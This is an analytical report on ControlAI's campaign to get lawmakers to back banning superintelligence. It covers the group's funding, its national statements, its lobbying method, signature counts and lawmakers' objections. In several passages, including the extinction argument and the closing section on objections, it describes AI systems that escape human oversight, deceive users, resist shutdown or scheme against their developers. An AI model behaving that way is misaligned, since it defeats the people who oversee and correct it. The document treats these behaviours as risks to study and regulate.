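# ControlAI's campaign to ban superintelligence

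## What ControlAI is and what its statement asks for

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Since November 2024, its staff have met lawmakers one at a time, explained why they think such systems could cause human extinction, and asked each lawmaker to support a short public statement by name. The campaign began in the United Kingdom and has spread to Canada, Germany and the United States. The statement's wording differs between countries, and the British text asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems rather than a prohibition.

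### Origins, people and money

Andrea Miotti, its chief executive, founded ControlAI in October 2023 in response to the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The large AI companies were then promoting "responsible scaling policies", voluntary rules under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. ControlAI saw these as permission to keep scaling and lobbied to keep them out of the summit's communiqué. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, published by ControlAI, lists the communiqué's failure to endorse them among the group's achievements, though governments negotiate such texts in private and outsiders can hardly tell whose lobbying mattered. ControlAI was already polling the public about a ban. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), another pressure group's newsletter, reported a poll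 by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60% of the British public backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

ControlAI then ran two more short campaigns. In late 2023 it opposed a last-minute attempt to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, from the European Union's AI Act. The exemption failed, and ControlAI again claims credit in its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. From December 2023 to June 2024 the group campaigned against deepfakes. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators endorsed its goal of banning them "across the supply chain". British legislators had therefore backed a ban proposed by ControlAI before the superintelligence campaign began, which makes the lack of a ban in the later statement more noticeable.

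ControlAI's leaders explain this early period in two compatible ways. In their April 2026 funding appeal, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call the deepfakes campaign a sincere effort that they dropped after refining their thinking. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) says the short campaigns were there "to get things going funding-wise", and that the money for sustained work on superintelligence came afterwards. One commenter under that post called the deepfakes campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down, but Alfour rejected the charge. Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence.

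Connor Leahy is ControlAI's US Director. Miotti says in comments on an online forum that Leahy recently moved to America and leads the work there from Washington. Leahy also co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, which is the basis for the report that ControlAI grew out of that company. First-hand accounts confirm that the two organisations share people, but not that one grew out of the other. Conjecture's *Our Story* lists Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour as its founders in March 2022. Alfour devised ControlAI's method of approaching lawmakers, and the podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as an adviser to the group. But *Our Story* does not mention ControlAI, and neither does the two-year review that Leahy (2024) published in *Conjecture* when ControlAI was four months old. ControlAI's page on its first campaign gives a founding date but names no parent organisation. A second-hand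 account, Longterm Wiki's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti*, calls Miotti a co-founder of Conjecture, which contradicts Conjecture's own list of founders.

Miotti and colleagues wrote that ControlAI's team had fewer than 15 people in 2025, and that one employee with no previous policy experience ran its work in Canada. ControlAI's *About Us* describes two legal entities, a British company limited by guarantee and an American 501(c)(4), a tax category for non-profits that engage in advocacy. Neither is a charity that can receive tax-deductible donations.

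Little about ControlAI's funding is public. The most specific figure comes from Germany, where lobbyists must register with parliament. The Bundestag (2026) lists a ControlAI entity with a Washington address that received between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts from February to December 2025. Essentially all of it was an unrestricted donation from Secure Future Research. The address suggests that the entry covers only the American body, and the sum would not pay even half of a 15-person staff, so most of ControlAI's money must come from elsewhere. Its 2026 appeal asks for $50 million a year and estimates that this would give it roughly a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, rising to about 30% with $500 million. The appeal describes these probabilities as mostly gut feeling.

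### Superintelligence and the case for fearing it

The extinction argument starts with how companies make AI. They train large systems on data instead of designing them part by part, and nobody can examine a finished system and reliably predict what it will do in a new situation. The companies also intend to hand AI research over to AI. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House's science office, argues that no country or company will control what happens after that, because the systems doing the research will soon outpace human researchers. If a system much more capable than people then pursued aims that conflicted with theirs, people would have no reliable way to stop it, and it would have reason to prevent them from trying.

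Researchers outside ControlAI make related arguments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from agency, the ability to plan and pursue goals without supervision across almost every task that humans perform, and proposes a "Scientist AI" as a possibly safer path. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) warns of misuse and geopolitical instability as well as the risk that the system itself turns against people.

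The main question is whether anyone can find a way to control superintelligence before it can be built. Miotti and colleagues concede in a footnote that some experts have ideas for building it safely. They say that none of these ideas has broad support, and that most experts can agree only that superintelligence will not kill anyone if nobody builds it. That last point is true but close to a tautology. It gives a reason for caution while the experts disagree, but does not show that the other approaches would fail.

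ControlAI defines superintelligence in more than one way. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the page that sets out its method, defines it as "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined". Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The first definition compares a system's intelligence with that of all humanity together, while the second compares its power with that of one actor at a time, so the most it requires is exceeding the strongest state. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that out-thought all of humanity inside a sealed laboratory might have little power, and one that controlled enough money or weapons might overwhelm a nation while being far less intelligent than humanity combined.

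The submission to the White House's science office sets a much lower threshold. It would forbid, among other things, AI that surpasses "human intelligence in general tasks", and it warns against building even artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. These differences matter far more in a law than in a slogan, because a ban with a lower threshold would stop more of current AI development.

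### The British statement

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK has four sentences. In the first, the signatory notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The quotation comes from the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. That one-sentence statement ranks the risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, won Nobel Prizes the following year. Alfour says he shares this document with lawmakers more than any other piece of evidence, but concedes that it is getting old and that the people involved have been less explicit since.

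A parliamentarian who agrees to the first sentence is accepting an accurate report of what other people said, and can do so without having formed a view on extinction. The 2023 warning did not call for a ban or mention superintelligence, and several of its signatories were running companies that kept building more capable systems.

The second sentence praises specialised AI, such as in science and medicine, for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services. This lets a lawmaker sign without appearing hostile to technology. It also makes the distinction the whole campaign depends on, between tools with a limited purpose and systems that could outmatch people generally. Most of the AI that the public now uses, such as general-purpose chatbots, fits neither category. Only the statement's last sentence might cover these chatbots, depending on whether they count among "the most powerful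 AI systems".

The third sentence is the first in which the signatory makes their own claim about the danger, which is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The text does not define superintelligence, and this sentence is about security, not extinction. The claim is still strong, because it says "would" rather than "could". A lawmaker who believes it has some reason to want a ban, though the statement does not draw that conclusion.

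The statement's request is in its fourth sentence, which says the UK can secure the benefits of AI and reduce the risks "by delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. The Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, when it said it would regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour MPs and opposition members who sign are therefore asking the government to keep its own promise, and do not have to endorse anything new.

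The statement does not contain the words "ban", "prohibit" or "treaty". Parliament could fully satisfy the request with a law requiring companies to test their largest models and report serious incidents, and a company that obeyed this law could still work towards superintelligence.

### The Canadian and German statements

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada opens with another definition of superintelligent AI, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight ...". This definition describes the harm a system could do and makes no comparison with human intelligence. The statement then says that several competing efforts to build such systems are under way, and ends by demanding that Canada negotiate with other governments to ban the development of superintelligence, on the principle of "trust but verify". The phrase comes from the nuclear arms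 talks of the 1980s and implies an agreement with inspections.

The Canadian text also states the 2023 warning more strongly than the original did. According to the Canadian text, experts say that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The original sentence called for both risks to be treated as priorities, but did not say that they were equal in size. The Canadian text is narrower than the British one in that its only specific request concerns international negotiation. It mentions protecting Canadians from superintelligence developed "at home and abroad", but proposes no domestic regulation.

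The English page of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany repeats the Canadian text with "Germans" in place of "Canadians", but its last sentence still calls on Canada, presumably instead of Germany, to negotiate the agreement. Further down, the page invites members of the House of Lords to sign. Because of these errors, the page is not a reliable guide to the exact words that members of the Bundestag have endorsed in German, so German signatures are best left out of any precise comparison.

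Signing the Canadian statement therefore means supporting prohibition, but signing the British one does not. Some British signatories have said elsewhere that they want a ban, but they can't be identified from their signatures alone. ControlAI is careful about this distinction in places. Its page on the Direct Institutional Plan describes British supporters as recognising extinction risks from AI and supporting binding regulation, which is a fair summary of the statement, except that the statement's first sentence is less direct. Miotti and colleagues call the statement an intermediate goal that makes an international ban "somewhat easier to achieve". The home page is less careful. Under a headline about prohibiting superintelligence, it counts more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of a single "superintelligence campaign", so a visitor could easily conclude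 that all of them had endorsed prohibition.

The gap matters because a ban would have serious drawbacks. Miotti and colleagues accept that it would at a minimum slow general-purpose AI significantly and mean giving up economic and military advantages, and they expect governments to come under pressure to settle for half-measures. None of these drawbacks appear in the British statement. Its last sentence pairs securing benefits with reducing risks, so a signature doesn't show that a lawmaker would hold firm once the drawbacks of a ban became clear.

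### The policies behind the statements

Before ControlAI asked anyone to sign its statement, it had set out its aims in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Kasten and Bilge, 2024), a three-phase plan that policymakers could follow to avoid extinction. The first phase, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that countries should introduce at once. *A Narrow Path* argues that, if carried out properly, these should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. The second, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the national measures last. Miotti has since written that it is unclear whether the work after a ban would include finding ways to develop superintelligence safely, but that a globally enforced ban has to come first in either case.

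The page on the Direct Institutional Plan reduces the national measures to four:

- a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence;
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities and on precursors, the steps thought to lead to superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- a duty on companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
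- a licensing system for advanced AI development.

The ban on deliberate development would be weak on its own, because intent is hard to prove and a company can always say that it is building a better assistant. The rule on precursors addresses this by prohibiting something an inspector could observe, such as AI systems carrying out AI research. This rule is also much broader. In the 2025 submission, it is that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", which, read literally, would cover a coding assistant that helps an engineer write training software.

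That submission also details the licensing scheme. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify the riskiest general-purpose models. Data centres able to perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a separate licence and would have to know who their customers were. This second threshold is low. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips reach it in theory, and a data centre of that size would need about three years at full capacity to train one model at the first threshold. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model. An independent regulator would run the system, with a board that could order dangerous models shut down.

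Regulation and prohibition are most alike in the third measure, proof before running. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, in an endorsement of the Canadian campaign, writes that developers cannot at present comply with any effective regulation "because they do not understand what they are building". If he is right, a law that required real proof of safety would halt the most advanced development without explicitly banning it, while a law that required only tests and reports would not halt it. A British parliamentarian can sign ControlAI's statement with either law in mind.

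## How the Direct Institutional Plan wins lawmakers' signatures

ControlAI collects signatures through its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), which has two steps. The first is to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone who has a part in the democratic process and convince each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI counts ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups among these people, as well as lawmakers. Any citizen or organisation can carry out the plan independently.

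ControlAI dates the plan to March 2025, but its staff had already been briefing British lawmakers for months. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first briefings took place in September 2024 and systematic work began in November. ControlAI treated that first winter as a pilot and published the plan once the pilot had produced signatures.

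### From awareness to a treaty

Andrea Miotti (2026), summarising the group's results for the previous year, writes that most decision-makers have never heard that superintelligence might cause extinction. Governments that don't understand the danger will not spend money, political will and diplomatic leverage on it, and they will lose interest when circumstances change. Awareness therefore has to come first, and informed governments can then pass national laws against developing superintelligence. Once enough countries take the risk at least as seriously as nuclear war, they can form a coalition and negotiate an agreement modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The coalition would enforce it with inspections, monitoring and sanctions.

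ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign publicly, not just agree in private, because it wants the risk to become common knowledge, so that people know about it and know that others do too. A lawmaker who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a list of colleagues' names makes it safer to speak.

Alfour describes the plan's stages in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* as attention, information, persuasion and action. He considers persuasion the easiest and says ControlAI more or less skips it, because people who learn of an extinction risk already want to stay alive. One commenter replied that this might work for "fake" actions such as signing a vague statement, but that lawmakers would have to accept the underlying worldview to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wants a sequence of publicly verifiable actions, each harder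 and more important than the last. That plan is reasonable, but it doesn't yet answer the commenter's objection, since signing is the easiest action in the sequence and gives little indication of how many lawmakers would take the harder ones.

### One lawmaker's route to a signature

For most British lawmakers, the process starts with an email from an organisation they don't know. García Martínez at first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people, so she began writing to the others as well. Her paper *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* recommends following up relentlessly and never reproaching anyone for a late reply. Parliamentarians receive so much correspondence that a reply often depends on the email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry with her for persisting, and some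 thanked her.

The briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. The lawmaker probably knows little about the subject. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so their offices rarely have anyone to research AI. Several MPs and staffers also told her that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

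ControlAI's staff present the experts' warnings, explain why the danger might be real, and then ask the lawmaker to support the statement. MPs and staffers who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but she kept the word. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask which colleagues might be interested, and requests an introduction if she has had trouble reaching them.

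After a lawmaker signs, ControlAI hopes for a public statement in the lawmaker's own words and then for action in parliament, such as a question to a minister or a debate. García Martínez learned to raise these possibilities early after a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. Far fewer lawmakers seem to take these steps than sign. lgonza, who belongs to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and co-wrote an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that resulted from the briefings, compared with 125 signatures. By that count, at most about one in six signatories has made a statement.

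### Counting the signatures

The pilot won the support of more than 20 lawmakers in less than three months, which by ControlAI's account was more than one in three of those it briefed. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and the share was still one in three. The total passed 100 in the week of 11 December 2025, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported, and Alfour put it at 112 the following February. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

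García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to be first. Support then grew steadily to between 40 and 50 through one briefing after another. After that, growth sped up as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

The dated totals support her account for 2025 but not for 2026. ControlAI had roughly 25 supporters in mid-May 2025 (one in three of 70 lawmakers) and gained about 75 more in the seven months to December, or 11 a month. Over the next five months it gained about 25, or five a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" on 30 July 2026, and ControlAI used the same figure in August. That rounded figure could include a few new supporters,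 and some earlier ones may have lost their seats when Scotland and Wales elected new legislatures in May. ControlAI may also have been focusing on legislation by then. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter calling for a ban, which *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes, but the letter is a different text and does not update the total.

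The conversion rate also rose. By May 2026, about 48.5% of the lawmakers who were not already supporters when ControlAI met them had gone on to sign. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings in Britain, which would account for about 78 of the 125 supporters at that rate, so at least 47 must have signed by some other route. The real number is probably higher, because some meetings were follow-ups and others included only staff. Of the more than 150 meetings García Martínez had held by February, only 126 were first briefings given directly to a parliamentarian, which would yield about 61 signatures at the same rate.

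Some of the others agreed before their meeting had properly started, and some signed by email, which ControlAI invites members of both Houses to do. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails alone brought in between five and ten. This fits García Martínez's description of support spreading from one parliamentarian to another. It also means more than a third of the supporters may have signed without a full briefing, which is awkward for a theory that depends on lawmakers understanding the risk deeply enough to accept real sacrifices.

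Several things could explain the rise from a third to a half. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, a longer list of names may have made signing feel safer, and some lawmakers briefed early may have signed months later. Introductions may also have brought in people who were already sympathetic. The 48.5% rate can't be used as a forecast for Parliament as a whole, because the lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are not a random sample of their colleagues.

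### The Lords debates of January 2026

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He began with a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about future AI systems that might evade human control. He called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Fairfax of Cameron*. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister who had signed the statement, named a shared definition of artificial general intelligence as the first of three essentials for keeping advanced AI safe, according to the official transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

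The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate shows how little progress the government had made on the regulation called for in the statement. Ministers had not published a bill, and in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas where action might be needed "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament, he too thanked ControlAI for its support. One speaker called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct countries that tried. This objection concerns the hardest step in ControlAI's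 theory, in which a coalition of willing countries must constrain an unwilling one that is home to most of the leading companies.

The UK government rejected the call for a moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, argued that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). She said this was the way "that will keep us safest of all" (Church Times). On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence might arrive, and Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament).

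ControlAI says its campaign led to both January debates. This claim has much better support than its claims about the Bletchley summit, because both opening speakers thanked the group by name. The debates were a modest achievement, since Lords debates of this kind end without a vote and, as one critic of Alfour's post pointed out, the House discusses five to ten subjects every working day. Another campaign group, PauseAI UK, helped organise a debate among MPs in December 2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

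### Canada, Germany and the United States

According to Miotti, ControlAI's work in Canada led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti and a ControlAI colleague, Samuel, both testified. Other witnesses included Connor Leahy, David Krueger, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Several of them have long argued for stopping or tightly restricting superintelligence, so Parliament heard the case for a ban directly, though the hearings are weaker evidence of how persuasive legislators found it.

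ControlAI's one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign. That is a smaller share than in Britain, but they have endorsed a ban.

ControlAI also had one employee in Germany in March 2026. Miotti wrote then that the total number of lawmakers briefed in the two countries had doubled in two months, from about 50 to more than 100. ControlAI's headline totals include no German supporters.

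In the United States, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings since mid-2025 for "members of Congress and staff". Most were evidently for staff. In May 2026, lgonza reported that the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee had briefed 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 congressional offices. Briefing staff is normal in Washington, but the American total is hard to compare with the British one because most of the British meetings were with parliamentarians themselves. The American team asks for a global prohibition and does not support proposals that do not address extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres.

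These results suggest that a newcomer can get meetings with lawmakers in several countries. They do not yet show that British conversion rates will hold in other countries, and lgonza concedes that one cannot tell from the data how much of the success is due to the plan and how much to ControlAI's skill in carrying it out.

### How ControlAI compares with other British campaigns

lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and still belong to. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, and they publish enough figures for readers to check the main claims.

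The headline figure is that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. It is based on 16 months from December 2024, and counting from García Martínez's first briefings in September lowers the rate to about 75. ControlAI's total also includes peers and devolved members, whereas the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, counted only MPs. The table uses lgonza's figures and start date, and the rates for MPs are calculated from them.

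| Campaign | Supporters | Period | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | about 5.5 years | 45 | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

If only MPs are counted, ControlAI no longer leads Zero Hour, and the People's Pledge was more than twice as fast. The claim about efficiency also weakens. ControlAI gained about 31 lawmakers a year for each person working on Parliament. Zero Hour gained 22 if it had two such staff, or 45 if it had one, though it could also draw on thousands of registered supporters. The comparison also puts Zero Hour at a disadvantage because it sets Zero Hour's average over five and a half years against ControlAI's first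 16 months.

The number of MPs is uncertain. If the 93 Westminster supporters are split almost equally between MPs and peers, about 46 are MPs, but a commenter who went through the list in February 2026 found only 35. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the supporters gained between February and May were MPs.

Another of lgonza's figures, that ControlAI had won over 8.9% of "all parliamentarians", includes devolved legislators among the supporters but not in the total. The 125 supporters include 32 devolved members, but 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the Commons and Lords alone. The 93 Westminster supporters are about 6.6% of that total. If the 279 or so devolved seats are added to it, all 125 supporters make up 7.4%. The assessment compares its 8.9% with the 6.8% of local councillors who signed a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge in two months, but the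 corrected Westminster figure is slightly lower than that.

The paper's best argument is that ControlAI started from a harder position than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and an early signature from Boris Johnson. Hardly any legislator anywhere had publicly acknowledged extinction risk from AI before ControlAI began. The difference is real, but the paper overstates it by claiming that ControlAI had no prior relationships or public sentiment to draw on. ControlAI's deepfakes campaign had signed up dozens of British legislators only months earlier, and its 2023 poll had found majority support for a ban. The paper also rates ControlAI's request as demanding, although the British statement only asks the government to keep an existing promise.

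Signatures are a limited measure, as the authors accept. The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, but by May 2026 ControlAI could point only to the two debates and an amendment that MPs had not yet considered. Nobody can tell how many supporters would have come to similar views without a briefing, as AI became more prominent in the news. The critic who counted 35 MPs looked up five of them at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence.

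Supporters also want different things. Baroness Berger, one of the campaign's most prominent backers, told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities", formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails against it. She also wants global regulation. A government could do much of this while building more powerful AI of its own.

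Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, but ministers decide what the government puts before Parliament, and the AI industry meets ministers far more often than ControlAI does. lgonza's assessment of official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry had 314 meetings, nearly nine times as many as everyone else combined. The assessment cautions that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and is not evidence of undue influence. The disclosures also leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, so they understate the access of anyone who uses those channels. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but the department's records for those 15 months show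 no ministerial meetings with the group.

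## How the campaign words its message and recruits the public

ControlAI's staff open a briefing by quoting other people, which is also how the British statement opens. García Martínez first presents the 2023 warning and its signatories. She writes that if she began by telling a parliamentarian that AI could cause human extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from an advocacy group. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two pioneers of modern AI research, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers scan the page and remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She then explains what worries the signatories. For the risk of losing control of AI, she quotes officials such as Peter Kyle, who as technology secretary told a security conference in 2025 that it "would be catastrophic".

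This order also gives lawmakers who sign an answer they can repeat if colleagues or constituents ask why they signed. A half-remembered technical argument wouldn't help them. At least one supporter, Lord Fairfax, has used the opening almost word for word. In a January 2026 speech that he prepared with ControlAI's help, he cited "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament.

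Relying on authority is a weak strategy because other authorities disagree. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The 2023 list shows that many eminent people take the danger seriously, but not that they are a majority. A lawmaker who remembers only the names will struggle to answer an expert who disagrees.

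### Choosing the words

The MPs and staffers who predicted that nobody would sign a text containing "extinction" nearly persuaded García Martínez. In her second post, she gives two reasons for keeping the word. Experts had chosen it, and she did not think she knew better than they did. She also considers how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and needs much more evidence to change a central message than a minor one. Lawmakers have since signed the text with the word in it, though it is unclear whether a milder text would have attracted more of them.

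Party made less difference to her meetings with Labour and Conservative lawmakers than she had expected. It mattered less than whether a lawmaker had a background in computer science, had worked on problems that need international coordination, such as the environment, or had a child working in technology. She tells every party the same thing, and writes, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Her reasons are partly moral and partly practical, since lawmakers talk to one another and would notice if the message changed.

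ControlAI's request has changed over time. In February 2025 Miotti argued for "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" in TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. A year later García Martínez wrote that her conversations with parliamentarians had moved on to the case for prohibition as they came to understand the issue. Miotti had been open about that aim, and also told TIME that nobody should pursue superintelligence before knowing how to prove it safe. Still, someone who signed early may have heard mostly about targeted rules.

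Staff avoid terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", or explain them in ordinary words, and rely on a few memorable lines. One is that AI is "grown, not built", because companies train it on data instead of writing it line by line. García Martínez says lawmakers are surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. The line prepares them for this, and without that preparation her descriptions of such behaviour would sound like science fiction.

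García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch fixed and uses the rest to try new examples on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and more readily admit what they haven't understood. With parliamentarians, she watches for the moment they write something down. She also tells them early what they can do, because a danger this large, unlike a complaint about local buses, can make a single lawmaker feel powerless.

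### The argument from other industries

Once the experts' warnings have the lawmaker's attention, García Martínez argues for regulation by comparing AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies must complete trials before they sell a medicine, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She sets the argument out in two premises and a conclusion, which in slightly different words are:

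1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. Companies in high-risk sectors must meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI companies should also have to meet strict safety standards.

She notes that a critic could either call the existing standards excessive or deny that AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold. Few politicians want to argue for weaker rules on bridges, so critics are more likely to dispute the similarity. Engineers can define a test that a bridge must pass because they know roughly what it will carry and how steel fails. But general-purpose AI has no fixed use, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a system would escape control. A critic could also deny that AI is a high-risk technology. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

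ControlAI treats the lack of a test as a reason for more caution. García Martínez quotes *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote and which argues that every high-risk engineering field requires predictability and controllability. On that view, developers should not build a system if they can't predict what it will do. This answers critics who say that AI is too different to test. It doesn't answer those who doubt that AI is dangerous, because an unpredictable product doesn't need to be banned if it can do little harm.

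The conclusion also supports only binding standards, which the British statement requests, and not a ban. Medicines regulators approve drugs that pass their trials, and they let companies develop drugs in the laboratory before proving them safe. ControlAI, however, fears that superintelligence could escape control before anyone sells it. To justify a ban, ControlAI also needs the premise that nobody can currently show a superintelligent system to be safe.

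### What lawmakers object to

García Martínez describes several objections from lawmakers but doesn't say how often she heard each one or whether her replies changed anyone's mind. She writes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor an idea is stupid, so they probably had more doubts than they voiced.

Some suggest that AI company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak about it. Employees have also resigned from AI companies over safety, some giving up shares worth millions of dollars.

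Her reply has become stronger since she published it in May 2025. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. People who quit have little reason to advertise their former employer, so the hype theory is a poor explanation for their warnings. Sincere estimates can still be wrong, though, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement.

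One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and most people quickly concede that they don't. A better reply would use ControlAI's own account of the technology. A board can only stop a danger that it recognises, and the company's engineers may not know what their system will do. Even a cautious board would worry that a competitor might go ahead.

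A more pessimistic group pointed out that governments haven't managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they could hardly control something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez uses the same example to argue that governments should act before a technology exists, since nobody can uninvent it after its release. She is right that rules are easier to impose before an industry has billions of users. But the pessimists also questioned whether governments are competent to regulate technology at all, and an international ban would demand more of them than removing videos does.

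Other lawmakers assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. García Martínez explains that the system would only need to work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best for its own long-term goals.

### What the YouGov poll measured

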